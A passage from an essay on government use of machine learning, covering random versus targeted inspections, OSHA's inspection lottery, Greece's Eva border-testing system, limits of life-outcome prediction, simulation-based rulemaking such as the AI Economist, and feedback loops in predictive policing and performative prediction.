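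The simplest remedy is to inspect some sites at random. The Internal Revenue Service has for decades audited a random sample of taxpayers as well as those it suspects. If the invented agency inspected 300 of its 9,000 unvisited sites at random, it could expect to find about 6 violations at a true rate of 2 percent and about 30 at 10 percent. Chance would hardly ever produce a gap that large. But if the agency can make only 1,000 inspections a year, it must give up 300 targeted ones, which would have uncovered 60 violations at the usual rate of one in five. It would therefore catch between 30 and 54 fewer violations that year. The loss would be smaller if it gave up the targeted inspections least likely to find violations.

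### What an inspection would change

Knowing which sites are dangerous does not tell an agency where inspections would prevent the most injuries. Suppose one factory will have ten serious injuries over five years whether or not anyone inspects it, because its managers ignore citations. Another will have six without an inspection and three with one. A system that predicts injuries will rank the first factory higher, even though only an inspection of the second would prevent any.

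Economists write Y(0) for a factory's injuries without an inspection and Y(1) for its injuries with one. The effect of the inspection is Y(1) − Y(0). Only one of the two occurs at a given factory, so nobody can look up the effect in the records, however many there are. *Ground(less) Truth* notes that developers often train decision software to predict observed outcomes without considering how the decision itself affects them. This can do harm. A factory that inspectors visit every year may have few injuries because of those visits, and a system that uses only the low count will give inspectors a reason to stop visiting.

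A lottery avoids much of this problem, and the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), the federal regulator of workplace safety, happened to run one. From 1999 to 2014, it drew up yearly lists of workplaces with high injury rates. Its local offices often could not inspect every workplace on their lists, so each office entered the number it could manage, and software picked that many at random. *Improving Regulatory Effectiveness through Better Targeting* (Johnson, Levine and Toffel, 2023) compares the workplaces picked from the 2001 to 2010 lists with those that were not picked. It finds that an inspection led to 2.4 fewer serious injuries over the next five years, a fall of 9 percent.

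Employers supplied the injury counts, which is a weakness. An inspection might lead a careless employer to keep fuller records, making injuries seem to rise, or a dishonest one to hide injuries. When Johnson and colleagues left out workplaces that OSHA had cited for bad record-keeping, the estimated benefit grew slightly. An earlier study by the same three researchers also supports the result. It found that injuries and their costs fell after random inspections, with no evidence of lower employment, according to the Department of Labor's *Randomized Government Safety Inspections Reduce Worker Injuries with No Detectable Job Loss*.

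Johnson and colleagues then asked how many more injuries OSHA could have prevented with the same number of inspections. They trained one model to predict each workplace's injuries and another to estimate how far an inspection would reduce them. Choosing workplaces by the estimated reduction would have prevented up to twice as many injuries as OSHA's own method, and choosing them by predicted injuries would have done nearly as well. Either approach would have been worth up to $850 million over the decade.

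This is encouraging for agencies that have only predictions, because here a prediction was a good substitute for an estimate of cause and effect. But the researchers could establish this only because OSHA had held a lottery. Their Regulatory Review article, *Making Workplaces Safer Through Machine Learning*, points out that the workplaces with the worst injury records may not be the ones where an inspection does the most good, and in another field the two groups might differ much more.

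The two models also differ in how far anyone can check them. Johnson and colleagues could compare predicted injuries with the injuries that later occurred, and the predictions accounted for about 70 percent of the variation. They could not check the second model's estimates for individual workplaces in this way, because they say the effect of an inspection on a particular workplace is unobservable. An official who sends an inspector to a factory because the second model ranks it highly can know that such choices work on average, but can never find out whether that inspection worked.

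### How quickly records go out of date

OSHA's older records remained useful in later years. Johnson and colleagues trained models only on the lists from 2001 to 2006 and applied them to workplaces on the lists from 2007 to 2010. The benefits were similar to those from models trained on the whole decade, presumably because factories change their machines and managers slowly.

They also checked whether firms would behave differently if OSHA changed its targets, since that too would make old data misleading. Workplaces just above the cut-off for OSHA's main list were 31 percentage points more likely to be inspected than those just below it. Yet among workplaces that were not inspected, those just above the cut-off had no fewer injuries afterwards. This is only limited evidence that firms would not react to new targets, because OSHA did not tell firms they were on the list and the cut-off usually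 moved from year to year, so few managers could have known they were near it. Firms might respond much more to a targeting rule they could read.

In an epidemic, data can go stale within days. Greece reopened its borders in the summer of 2020 with enough tests for about one in six arriving households. From August 6 to November 1 it used a learning system called Eva, at all 40 of its points of entry, to pick the travellers to test. Bastani, Drakopoulos and colleagues, in *Efficient and Targeted COVID-19 Border Testing via Reinforcement Learning*, explain how the system they designed worked:

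1. Each household filled in a form at least 24 hours before arrival, giving its country and region of origin and the age and gender of the person who completed it.
2. Once a week, the system sorted travellers into types. A type was normally a country, but a region became a type of its own if recent tests showed notably more infections there than in the rest of the country.
3. Every day, the system estimated the share of infected travellers in each type, ignoring results more than 16 days old.
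4. It then allocated the day's tests, within a fixed number for each port. Some went to types about which it had little recent information, and the rest to types with high estimates.
5. Laboratories returned the results within 24 to 48 hours, and the system used them in its next estimates.

The third step was difficult because only about two travellers in 1,000 were infected, so a single positive result could make a small country look alarming. The system therefore blended a type's own results with the average for countries in the same travel category:

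estimate = (a + positives) / (a + b + tests)

The values a and b come from the results for the whole category, and a / (a + b) is its average infection rate. With invented values of a = 0.5 and b = 249.5, the average is 0.2 percent. If 1 of 100 travellers from a small country tests positive, the raw rate is 1 percent but the estimate is 1.5/350, or about 0.43 percent. If 100 of 10,000 test positive, the raw rate is the same but the estimate is 0.98 percent, because the larger sample outweighs the average.

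In the fourth step, the system ranked types by a score that rose with both the estimated infection rate and the uncertainty around it. Bastani and colleagues explain that if it had tested only the types that looked worst, within days it would have had no recent results for many others and could have missed a sudden rise among them. The exploratory tests dealt with the selective-labels problem much as a random audit would, except that they never stopped. The designers tuned the system so that every type with enough arrivals got at least 500 tests a fortnight, roughly the number needed to distinguish an infection rate of 0.5 percent from one of 0.1 percent. Because laboratory results were delayed, the system would otherwise have kept picking the top-ranked type all day. To prevent this, it reduced a type's uncertainty after allocating each test to it, as though an average result had already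 come in.

The designers estimate that in August and September Eva found 1.85 times as many infected travellers without symptoms as random testing would have. The figure fell to 1.36 in October, when fewer people arrived and Greece could test nearly a third of them. In the peak months Eva also found 1.25 to 1.45 times as many as testing based on the published cases, deaths or positive-test rates of each traveller's country. These comparisons are modelled, because Greece did not run the other policies alongside Eva. Roughly speaking, if travellers of some type had a one in ten chance of a test, each one tested counted as ten. This method works only if travellers who look safe also have some chance of a test. Eva's exploratory tests gave them that chance, so they also made it possible to evaluate the system.

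No official approved Eva's choice of whom to test, but officials kept the decisions with wider effects. The General Secretariat of Public Health set the number of tests at each port. The national committee of experts allowed laboratories to pool samples in groups of five but rejected larger pools and rapid tests. Eva's estimates helped the government's COVID-19 taskforce and the prime minister's office decide which countries to "grey-list", which meant that travellers from there had to bring a negative test. They grey-listed ten countries over the summer, and the requirement cut non-essential travel by about 39 percent.

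The designers could in theory have automated grey-listing too, with a cut-off that balanced infections against lost visitors. But they found it hard to get officials to put a number on that trade-off, and the officials preferred to keep some flexibility. An estimated infection rate above 0.5 percent typically started a discussion, so in effect the officials went on making the judgement themselves. They were well placed to do so, because the designers met the government's COVID-19 committee twice a week and chose methods they could explain to people without technical training, as Bastani, Drakopoulos and colleagues report of their own work in *Interpretable Operations Research for High-Stakes Decisions*. If their account is right, officials had meaningful control of the grey list and supervised the individual tests from a distance, much as Los Angeles engineers supervise traffic lights.

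### How far anyone can predict a life

Agencies would also like to predict what will happen to particular people, such as which families will lose their homes. The Fragile Families Challenge, whose results Matthew Salganik and colleagues published in 2020, provides good evidence on whether this is possible. It used data from a study that had followed more than 4,000 American families since the birth of a child around 2000 and collected nearly 13,000 variables about them. The organisers gave 160 teams of researchers the data from birth to age nine, along with six outcomes at age fifteen for half of the families. The teams had to predict those outcomes for families whose results the organisers had withheld. The outcomes were the child's school grades and perseverance, whether the household suffered material hardship or eviction, and whether the main carer lost a job or took part in job training.

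The organisers scored the entries on a scale where 1 means perfect prediction and 0 means no better than guessing the average for everybody. The best entries scored about 0.2 for grades and material hardship and about 0.05 for the other four outcomes. The organisers built a simple benchmark from four variables: the mother's race, education and marital status at the birth, and an earlier measure of the outcome or something close to it. The best entries did only slightly better than this benchmark, despite the thousands of extra variables.

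*The InterModel Vigorish (IMV) as a flexible and portable approach* points out that the scores are hard to compare across outcomes, partly because some outcomes are much rarer than others. In the data the teams received, 6 percent of families had faced eviction, while 21 percent had a carer who lost a job. A system that predicted no evictions would be right for 94 percent of families but would miss every eviction, so it would be useless to a housing agency.

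Lundberg, Brown-Weinstock and colleagues (2024), in *The origins of unpredictability in life outcome prediction tasks*, interviewed 40 families from the study to find out why the predictions were wrong, and concluded that the causes may apply broadly. Some error will remain with any method, because a survey at age nine cannot record an illness or a neighbour's help at age twelve. Caseworkers face the same problem, so the Challenge is not evidence that officials would predict better than software.

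Later work has predicted some outcomes more successfully. *Large language models predict cognition and education* (2025) used childhood essays by people born in Britain in 1958. Its predictions were nearly as accurate as those from genetic data or expert assessments, or more accurate, so some of the earlier failure may have come from the kind of data the teams had. According to the paper, though, the result may not carry over to today's pupils. Cognition and schooling are also probably steadier than a tenancy or a job. Similar steadiness explains why the injuries in the OSHA study were so predictable. The researchers averaged them over five years, and a large factory will have more injuries than a small one almost every year, whereas an eviction is a single event in one family's life.

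### Using a system despite poor data

A system that scores 0.05 still produces a number for every family. Programmers can fit it, an agency can buy it, and its output will look just like that of a good system. Thin data therefore limit a system's accuracy, but they keep it out of government only if officials refuse to use inaccurate systems. In the 2017 argument, thin data are a technical barrier, but for inspections, benefits and licences, the barrier depends on how accurate people require a system to be.

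Governments under pressure will use poor data if they have nothing better. As far as Bastani and colleagues could tell, every European country except Greece and possibly Britain based its travel restrictions in early summer 2020 entirely on published figures for cases, deaths and positive tests. The researchers later tested whether models could use such figures to tell high-risk countries from low-risk ones, as judged by Eva's estimates for travellers without symptoms. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, four models scored between 0.504 and 0.523. A fifth, which could also learn lasting differences between countries, scored 0.622. These governments did not use machine learning to set the restrictions, so the example is only a parallel, but it is hard to see why software would have made them more cautious about poor data.

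A bad system will sometimes quickly embarrass the agency that runs it, as a defender of the argument might reply, but poor data can also hide the inaccuracy they cause. The invented inspectorate could truthfully announce that one in five of its visits uncovers a violation, and nobody would see the violations at the sites it never visits. If a learning system replaced the inspectors and picked much the same sites, its results would look equally good.

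### Experiments as a use of public power

Agencies can often get better data, but only by inconveniencing people or leaving them at risk. A random inspection takes up the time of a business that nobody suspects. Travellers whom Eva selected had to isolate for 24 to 48 hours while they waited for a result, including those it selected mainly to gather data on similar travellers. OSHA's lottery left some dangerous workplaces uninspected, though this is easier to defend because OSHA had too few inspectors to visit them all.

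Experiments are hardest to justify where mistakes do the most damage. To test a system's forecasts of pipeline bursts, the agency would have to leave open some pipelines that it predicts will burst. A court that wanted complete data on bail would have to release some defendants whom its judges consider dangerous. Few officials would agree to either, and perhaps none should, so the records of these decisions will stay incomplete.

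Where experiments are acceptable, somebody has to decide how many people to subject to them, and which people. An agency could decide this openly, for example by announcing that it will choose 300 of its 1,000 inspections by lot. In Greece, the designers periodically adjusted how much Eva explored, but they had to explain to officials why it made sense to use scarce tests on travellers who seemed to be only a moderate risk.

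## Writing rules by simulation

An agency that cannot experiment on the public can experiment on a computer model of the public. This matters most in rulemaking, because there are no data on the effects of a rule that nobody has tried. A regulator with forty years of injury reports from factories without machine guards has no data on what those factories would do if it required guards. Forecasts based on the old reports would not help much, since they predict injuries without showing what causes them. Coglianese and Lehr suggested in 2017 that agencies could simulate the missing data, but they expected this to work for only some rules. Researchers have since built systems much like the one they imagined.

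### A simulated regulator and its simulated firms

The method combines machine learning with an older technique called agent-based modelling. An agent in this sense is a simulated person or firm that observes its surroundings and acts to reach a goal. Programmers used to write out how each one makes decisions. In the newer version the simulated firms learn by reinforcement learning, which means that the software tries different actions, receives a numerical reward for each, and comes to favour the actions that earn more. Coglianese and Lehr explain how OSHA, the workplace safety regulator, might use this to choose a rule:

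1. Programmers write a set of candidate rules, including the option of no rule. The candidates can differ in whom they bind, what they require and what happens to a firm that disobeys.
2. The programmers build a mathematical model of the industry and place simulated employers in it, with a goal such as maximum profit.
3. Under each candidate rule, the simulated employers try out responses until they find the one that suits their goal best.
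4. A simulated OSHA scores the results with an objective function that the real OSHA has set, and selects the candidate with the highest score.

The result depends mostly on the third step, as an invented example shows. Suppose a machine guard costs $10,000 a year, inspectors visit one factory in twenty each year, and one candidate rule fines employers $300,000 for having no guard. An employer without a guard can expect to pay $15,000 a year in fines, so a simulated employer that maximises profit will fit one. But real managers who have never met an inspector may think the chance of a visit is only one in a hundred, expect to pay $3,000 a year, and go without the guard. The fine would then do little, and a different candidate, such as a grant towards the cost of guards, might score best. The assumption about managers can therefore change which rule scores best, even when the goal and the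 list of candidates stay the same.

People therefore have to supply the data, the candidate rules, the goal, any constraints, and a model of how the industry works before the simulation can start. Coglianese and Lehr think the model is the hardest part. In their hospital example, programmers could model only staff, patients and rooms, and use that model to generate realistic data about ways of moving patients that no hospital has tried. But for complex financial instruments or advanced industrial plants, the simulated data might look nothing like the real world.

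### A planner that learns to set taxes

The best-known system of this kind sets income tax. *The AI Economist* (Zheng, Trott and colleagues, 2021) describes a simulated economy in which workers and a government planner learn at the same time. Four or ten workers move around a grid, gather wood and stone, trade them, and build houses, earning between 10 and 30 coins per house depending on their skill. Each worker learns to maximise the benefit of its after-tax income minus the effort of earning it. At the start of each of ten tax years, the planner sets a rate for each of seven income brackets, and the simulation shares the revenue equally among the workers. The planner learns to maximise social welfare, measured either as the workers' average well-being, with extra weight for the poor, or as productivity multiplied by equality.

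Training the workers and the planner at the same time is unstable, because each side's best choice depends on what the other does. The researchers first trained the workers without any tax, then with largely random tax rates, so that the workers could respond sensibly to almost any tax schedule before the planner began to improve its own.

Their main benchmark was a formula by the economist Emmanuel Saez, which gives the best tax rate at each level of income:

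rate = (1 − G) / (1 − G + a × e)

Here G is the weight the planner gives to people above that income, a measures how quickly incomes thin out above it, and e is the elasticity, or how strongly incomes respond to tax. With invented values of G = 0.25 and a = 1.5, the rate is about 36 percent if the elasticity is 0.87 and about 14 percent if it is 3.

In a very simple economy, where 100 workers each decide once how much to work, the planner set nearly the same rates as the formula. The formula is known to be right for that economy, so the match was a good check on the planner. In the economy with trade, the planner did better than the formula. With four workers, it raised weighted well-being by about 8 percent and productivity times equality by about 12 percent. With ten workers, the gains were about 2 percent and 8.6 percent.

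The formula did worse because it assumes that one person's response to tax does not affect anyone else. When the tax rate on the most skilled builder rose, that worker bought less wood and stone, so the gatherers earned less even though the higher rate did not apply to them. A standard statistical estimate from the simulated tax records put the elasticity at about 0.87, but the formula produced the most welfare with a value of about 3. High earners also learned to lower their tax bill by bunching their income into some years and earning little in others. No programmer had written this trick into the simulation, and a legislature would want to know about it before passing a tax law.

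In an earlier version of the work, Zheng, Trott and colleagues (2020) paid online participants to play the building game in groups of four under different tax systems. In simulation, the planner had beaten the Saez formula by 16 percent on productivity times equality. With people, its tax schedule did only about as well as the formula on that measure, though it did better on weighted welfare. The researchers had switched off trading because they could not design a usable interface, and they had cut the income brackets to a third because people produced less. Some players also blocked others from reaching the wood and stone or trapped them in corners, which the simulated workers had never learned to do.

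The researchers fixed much of the result in advance. They chose the tax brackets, the workers' skills, the effort each action required and the measure of welfare, and they gave workers no way to emigrate, retrain or hire an accountant. Even the ranking of existing tax systems depended on the welfare measure. The Saez formula always beat a version of the American federal schedule on weighted well-being, but often lost to it on productivity times equality. In the published paper, Zheng, Trott and colleagues (2022) note that workers could not hide income from the planner, and they do not mean their conclusions to apply to the real world. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) likewise points out that the planner's advantage depends on the welfare measure and on people responding only through the modelled actions.

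In the review *Deep mechanism design* (2025), Tacchetti, Koster and colleagues, one of whom helped design the AI Economist, add that the original study produced tax rates above 50 percent at every income level and as high as 80 percent for lower earners. They doubt that any government would find these rates politically acceptable. They also describe a later application to COVID-19, which combined a standard model of how disease spreads with a model of lockdowns and unemployment. It reproduced some real trends, such as a strict response that eased over time. Infection is the kind of process that Coglianese and Lehr thought programmers could specify, but even here *Building a Foundation for Data-Driven, Interpretable, and Robust Policy Design* (2021), which reports the COVID-19 work, presents it as a proof of concept and does not endorse its policies for actual use.

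### A scheme that players voted for

The AI Economist's designers had to decide what counts as welfare. In *Human-centered mechanism design with Democratic AI* (2022), Koster, Balaguer and colleagues used votes as the objective function to try to leave that decision to the people affected.

The study used an investment game for four players. In each of ten rounds, one player received 10 coins and the other three received the same smaller or equal amount, between 2 and 10. Each player decided how many coins to put into a common fund, which grew by a factor of 1.6, and a scheme then divided the fund among them. If the scheme divides it equally, a player gets back only 0.4 of a coin for each coin they put in, so a selfish player contributes nothing. Yet if every player puts in 10 coins, each gets back 16.

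Koster and colleagues first recorded how people played and voted. They then trained neural networks to imitate them, because training on live players would have taken too long and cost too much. They used reinforcement learning to find the division scheme that won the most votes from the imitated players, tried it on new people, added their data and repeated the process. In the final tests, people played under the learned scheme and a rival, then voted for which one to play again for money.

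| Rival scheme | How it divided the fund | Votes for the learned scheme |
|---|---|---|
| Strict egalitarian | Equally | 66.2% |
| Libertarian | In proportion to the coins each player put in | 60.8% |
| Liberal egalitarian | By the share of their own coins that players put in | 54.5% |
| Trained on rational players | Mostly to the poorer players, if incomes were unequal | 57.2% |
| Human referees | As people with about an hour's training thought best | 63.3% |

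The learned scheme rewarded players for the share of their own coins that they contributed, but returned almost nothing to those who contributed less than about half. It did not win in the most unequal games, where one player received 10 coins and the others only 2 or 4 each. In those games it got 47.4 percent of the votes against the liberal egalitarian scheme, a statistical tie.

The most useful comparison for judging simulated rulemaking is with the scheme trained on rational players. To build it, the researchers kept the game and the training method but replaced the imitated people with software that maximised its own winnings. When incomes were unequal, this scheme favoured the three poorer players, who could outvote the richer one. Real players with 10 coins soon stopped contributing, and everybody ended up with less. When incomes were equal, it was about as popular as the scheme trained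 on imitated people. An agency that assumes firms are rational may therefore do well for some rules and badly for others, and it would need data on real behaviour to tell which.

The votes also left some decisions to the researchers, who chose the game, the growth factor, the group size, the online participants from Britain and the United States, and simple majority rule, which can sacrifice a minority. They gave the scheme no memory of earlier rounds, which let them display it as a readable chart. They also reject the idea of "AI government" and want elected people to remain responsible for putting policies into effect. A follow-up, *Using deep reinforcement learning to promote sustainable human behaviour* (2024), again trained a planner on models that imitated human players, but in a game with a shared resource that could run out. The planner gave more when there was more to give, and temporarily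 gave less to players who kept the proceeds for themselves. Human players ended up with more under this planner than under the baseline schemes.

These successes did not remove the original data problem. The simulated players imitated people who had played under other schemes, so the researchers had to hope that they would react realistically to the new one. Tacchetti and colleagues call this a general paradox, because designers need a good model of people to find a good scheme but need to see people under that scheme to build the model. One team dealt with it by starting from a random scheme and alternating between human play and retraining. After about seven cycles, people preferred the resulting scheme to strong rivals that researchers had designed. In an online game, seven cycles take some time and money. In workplace safety, each cycle would require a rule that binds real employers,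 and employers who knew their behaviour would shape the next rule might act to influence it.

### Simulated citizens made from language models

Language models seem to offer a way around the need for new behavioural data. Developers train these systems on large amounts of text, including many accounts of how people have reacted to taxes, bans and subsidies. A programmer can therefore describe a person and a proposed rule in ordinary words and ask the model how that person would respond. In *LLM Economist* (2025), for example, each simulated worker has a written biography based on census statistics and decides how much to work, while a planner searches for better tax rates. Its designers want to test fiscal policies this way before anyone applies them.

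The most encouraging evidence concerns surveys. *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion* (2024) used interviews with 1,052 people to build a simulated version of each. *Conditional Endorsement* (2026), which has simulated adults judge Canada's national AI strategy, reports that these versions reproduced the participants' answers to a long-running American survey 85 percent as accurately as the participants themselves did two weeks later. Because people don't repeat all their own answers, the simulations matched fewer than 85 percent of them. If a participant repeats 80 percent of her answers, for example, her simulated version would match about 68 percent of her answers.

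*Using AI to Simulate the Behaviour of European Populations* (2026) reports results for groups instead of individuals. Its system predicted the direction of differences between groups correctly 84.3 percent of the time, while predicting no difference would have scored 50 percent. About 6 in every 100 simulated answers would have to change to match the real distribution. However, these results come from survey families included in the system's training data, and a new rule raises questions that no survey has covered. The paper also cites more relevant evidence from SOCRATES, a model trained on individual responses to experiments. On studies outside its training data, SOCRATES matched the distribution of human answers 26 percent better than the model it was built from.

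Simulated people also tend to be too much alike. *Simulating Tenant Responses to Energy Policy Interventions with Transaction-Cost-Aware LLM Agent* (2026) cites Bisbee and colleagues' finding that language models can match the average answers in a survey but vary too little, and that small changes in the prompt's wording change the results. *Conditional Endorsement* cites other work in which models misrepresented identity groups and made their members seem more uniform than they are. This is a serious weakness in a tool for writing rules, because the people who cause a rule to fail are often unusual. A city that wants to know what a new heating charge will do to tenants needs to hear from the few who cannot pay or will find a way to avoid it, and a simulation that reproduces only the average tenant will leave them out.

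None of these figures shows how well simulated people predict behaviour under a new law, and none concerns firms. *LLM Powered Social Digital Twins* (2026) notes that most work of this kind is not calibrated to observed real-world behaviour. Tests on past laws would be only partly convincing, since a language model may have been trained on accounts of how those laws turned out. The method looks more promising where physical limits determine much of what happens. *What Makes LLM Agent Simulations Useful for Policy Practice?* (2025) describes a simulated stadium evacuation with up to 13,000 people. A language model chooses each person's destination, and ordinary programmed rules move people through the stadium, whose exits the planners already know.

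### Who chooses the simulator

Simulation loosens the data limit only by replacing missing facts about a rule with assumptions about how people will respond to it. An agency can check some of those assumptions separately, for example by asking managers how often they expect an inspection. It can also use a simulation to look for loopholes, which requires much less realism than finding the best rule. If simulated taxpayers discover a way to avoid a tax, lawyers can check whether it would work under the actual statute.

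Finding the best rule is riskier because an automatic search tends to pick rules whose benefits the simulator overestimates. Suppose 1,000 candidate rules would each prevent 100 injuries a year, and the simulator's estimates vary randomly around that figure with a standard deviation of 10. The rule with the highest estimate will appear to prevent about 132 injuries. With only three candidates, it would appear to prevent about 108. Searches can now cover far more than 1,000 rules. The AI Economist's planner could choose among 21 tax rates, from 0 to 100 percent in steps of 5, for each of seven brackets, which allows about 1.8 billion schedules. Nobody can write or read a list that long, though Coglianese and Lehr imagined programmers writing out the candidates in advance.

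Much of the political choice also lies in the simulator's assumptions. Tacchetti and colleagues note that estimates of the optimal tax rate in other work range from about 20 to 80 percent, depending on the elasticity researchers assume. Two governments with the same goal could therefore adopt very different tax policies because their economists disagreed about one number, and a minister who wanted low taxes could get them by choosing economists whose assumptions favor them. Zheng and colleagues warn that someone could manipulate a future version of their system to increase inequality and use its results to hide this.

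Finance ministries already rely on economic models with disputed assumptions, so a defender of simulation could say that little would change. Officials also have a better chance to intervene in rulemaking than in automatic shut-off orders, because a tax schedule is seven numbers that anyone can read, and it does not take effect until somebody enacts it. But officials can know what a rule requires without knowing why it is a good one. Zheng and colleagues say that their simulated economies are too complex for them to explain the planner's schedules intuitively. An agency that adopted such a rule could defend it only by defending the simulator, which its officials could hardly do if they had bought it from a contractor and never examined its assumptions.

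An agency could keep more control by testing a short list of rules in several simulators that make different assumptions about human behaviour, and by letting employers and unions submit their own. In the machine-guard example, the $300,000 fine would win in a simulator whose managers know the true chance of an inspection and fail in one whose managers underestimate it. Officials would then know to find out what managers believe before choosing between the fine and the grant.

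## Feedback: when a system's decisions become its training data

Agencies retrain learning systems because conditions change. Unlike a simulation, which can start afresh on each run, a real agency has to learn from the results of its earlier decisions, and many of the new records come from places where the system itself sent officials. This feedback loop can produce results far from what anyone intended, even if the goal stays the same and the software follows it throughout.

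### Two districts and one officer

Police in Los Angeles and other American cities have used software that forecasts where crimes will occur. *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) presents a simple model of how such software works. One officer covers two districts, A and B, and visits one of them each day. She records any crime she discovers there, and the other district adds nothing to the records that day. The aim is to divide her days in proportion to the crime in each district. Nobody knows the true proportion, so the software uses the proportion in the records.

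The model represents the records as an urn with one ball for each recorded crime, red for district A and black for district B. Each morning the software draws a ball at random, puts it back, and sends the officer to the matching district. If she finds a crime, the software adds another ball of that colour.

Suppose a visit uncovers a crime 10 percent of the time in A and 11 percent of the time in B. B should then get 11/21 of the visits, or 52.4 percent. Days without a discovery leave the urn unchanged, so only the recorded crimes matter. The chance that the next one will be in B is

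(B balls × 11) / (A balls × 10 + B balls × 11)

With one ball of each colour, the chance that the next recorded crime is in B is 11/21, or 52 percent, which is right. If the first recorded crime is in B, the urn then holds one red ball and two black ones, and the chance rises to 22/32, or 69 percent. After a second crime in B, it is 33/43, or 77 percent. If the first crime had been in A, the chance for B would have fallen to 11/31, or 35 percent. The first three recorded crimes will all be in the same district about half the time, compared with a quarter of the time if the officer had tossed a coin each morning to choose a district.

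Ensign and colleagues prove that if district B has a higher crime rate than district A, B's share of police visits approaches 100 percent in the long run. If the two districts have equal crime rates, the share settles at a random level that depends on the starting records. For example, if earlier policing left 600 recorded crimes in one district and 400 in the other, the first will keep getting about 60 percent of the visits.

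The proof assumes that the software keeps only a count of crimes, that residents report none, and that patrols do not change the crime rate. It also assumes that the officer discovers crimes at the true rate, which favors the software. Even then, the long-run result can take a very long time to appear. With rates of 10 and 11 percent, B's records must grow roughly 2,000-fold to halve the ratio of A's records to B's. Over any period that a police chief cares about, early luck and the starting records would matter more than the small difference in crime.

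### Retraining on the latest records

The loop runs much faster if the software discards old records. Discarding them is often sensible, and Greece's border-testing system ignored results more than 16 days old. But suppose the police retrain their software once a year on only the latest year's records, starting with a year in which the officer visited both districts equally often. Each retraining then multiplies the ratio of B's visits to A's by 1.1. Ignoring chance, the shares change as follows.

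| Number of retrainings | Share of visits to B |
|---|---|
| 0 | 50% |
| 1 | 52.4% |
| 5 | 61.7% |
| 10 | 72.2% |
| 20 | 87.1% |
| 30 | 94.6% |

The first retrained version divides the officer's time exactly right. Each later version follows the same instruction and fits its own data just as well, but divides the time worse than the version before it.

Ensign and colleagues propose discarding some of the crimes the officer discovers in each district, in proportion to how often the software sends her there. If she goes to B on 90 percent of days, the software drops 90 percent of the crimes she finds there and 10 percent of those she finds in A. The remaining crimes in B and A are in the ratio 0.9 × 0.11 × 0.1 to 0.1 × 0.10 × 0.9, which is 11 to 10. Weighting each crime in inverse proportion to the chance of a visit would have the same effect without discarding any data.

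As with Greece's border tests, neither correction works unless every district has some chance of a visit. Yet Ensign and colleagues describe police sending officers each day to the areas with the highest forecasts. The police must also record whether an officer discovered each crime or a resident reported it, because crimes that residents report do not depend on patrols in the same way and do not need the discount.

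### Oakland, Los Angeles and Baltimore

The worry about real software began with a simulation of Oakland, California. In *To predict and serve?*, Lum and Isaac (2016) studied PredPol, a commercial system that assumes each crime temporarily raises the chance of another in the same area. According to Mic's *Crime-prediction tool PredPol amplifies racially biased policing, study shows*, they used a public version of the algorithm and Oakland's crime records for 2010 to predict crime in 2011. The algorithm recommended sending officers to mostly black neighbourhoods where police were already going. Isaac told Mic that such software is "basically used as a tool to validate police decisions".

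To judge the forecasts against a measure of drug crime that did not come from the police, Lum and Isaac used public health data to estimate where drug users lived. When they fed newly discovered crimes back into the system, its forecasts moved well away from that estimate. One objection was that PredPol learns from crime reports, while the study had used arrests. The Human Rights Data Analysis Group's *FAQs on Predictive Policing and Bias* replies that the study's Oakland data were a version of the police department's crime reports.

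Ensign and colleagues ran their urn model on the same data. The Oakland district with the most records had 609 incidents, and a randomly chosen district had 7. Estimated drug use was much closer, at 3.69 and 2.36 incidents a day. The first district should therefore have received 61 percent of the patrols, but when the model learned only from crimes that officers discovered, it eventually sent all of them there. If reported crimes count as much as discovered ones, the formula for the basic urn gives the first district about 66 percent. Reports from the public can remove most of the error, provided that people in both districts report crimes at the true rate. Reports are less likely to help with drug use because few people who buy or sell drugs call the police.

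The researchers also simulated PredPol, retraining it every day on the previous 180 days of records. Across 300 one-year runs, its forecasts swung widely and did not settle at the right shares. With the correction, they still fluctuated considerably, but around those shares.

There is less evidence from working police forces. In a randomised trial in Los Angeles, human analysts chose 20 areas to patrol on some days and an algorithm chose them on others. The racial makeup of arrests did not differ significantly between the two kinds of day. But Semsar, Waters and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Comparative Simulation Study of the Fairness and Accuracy of Predictive Policing* that the trial did not examine where patrols would concentrate after long use of the algorithm. They also describe a simulation of Bogotá in which districts where victims seldom reported crimes got fewer predicted hot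 spots than they should have, even without feedback from patrols.

In a 300-day simulation of Baltimore, Semsar and colleagues compared predictive policing with hot spots policing, an older method that sends officers to areas with many past crimes. Both methods produced biased patrols through feedback. Predictive policing was fairer and more accurate on average over the period, but its bias grew faster, so it might do worse over a longer one. In some cases, the bias led to over-policing of White neighbourhoods. The simulation suggests that police can start this feedback loop without machine learning. The objection to learning systems here is mostly that they may speed up the loop and make it less likely that someone who knows the neighbourhoods will object.

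### When repeated retraining settles down

Police patrols affect what gets recorded, but a prediction can also change the outcome itself. If a bank predicts that a borrower is likely to default, it may charge her more interest, which makes default more likely. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, call such predictions performative and study what happens when an institution keeps retraining its model on the results. Other predictions defeat themselves. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) gives the example of a driving route that is forecast to be fast but becomes congested once enough drivers follow the forecast.

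Perdomo and colleagues write θ for the settings of a model and D(θ) for the data that arise when an institution uses it. The loss, ℓ, measures the model's error on each case. Repeated retraining means choosing new settings that minimise the average loss on the data produced by the old ones:

θ(next) = the θ that minimises the average of ℓ over D(θ now)

A model is stable if retraining returns the same model. Perdomo and colleagues prove that repeated retraining converges to a single stable model if

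ε < γ / β

- ε is the most that the data can shift when the model changes by one unit.
- β limits how much a shift in the data can change the slope of the loss, and so the pull on the model's settings.
- γ measures how sharply the loss curves upwards around the best settings, and so how firmly the data hold the model in place.

Each retraining reduces the distance to the stable model to at most εβ/γ of its previous value. The theorem requires a smooth loss with a single lowest point. For each of the theorem's conditions, Perdomo and colleagues give an example in which the condition fails and retraining never settles. Neural networks do not generally meet the requirement on the loss, but *Performative Prediction with Neural Networks* (2023) proves convergence under a different condition, based on changes in a model's predictions rather than its settings.

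A hypothetical tax office illustrates the condition. It predicts what percentage of returns in a trade are fraudulent, and audits more of them when the prediction is higher. Suppose the percentage it finds is always 2 plus half the percentage it predicted. If it first predicts 0 percent, it finds 2. After retraining, it predicts 2 and finds 3, and further rounds find 3.5 and then 3.75. The figure settles at 4 percent, as it would from a starting prediction of 10 percent. Here ε is 0.5, which is below the limit of 1, since γ and β are equal with squared error. If the office instead found 2 plus 1.2 times its prediction, the figure would go from 2 percent to 4.4 to 7.3, and keep rising until the office had no more auditors or no more fraud to find.

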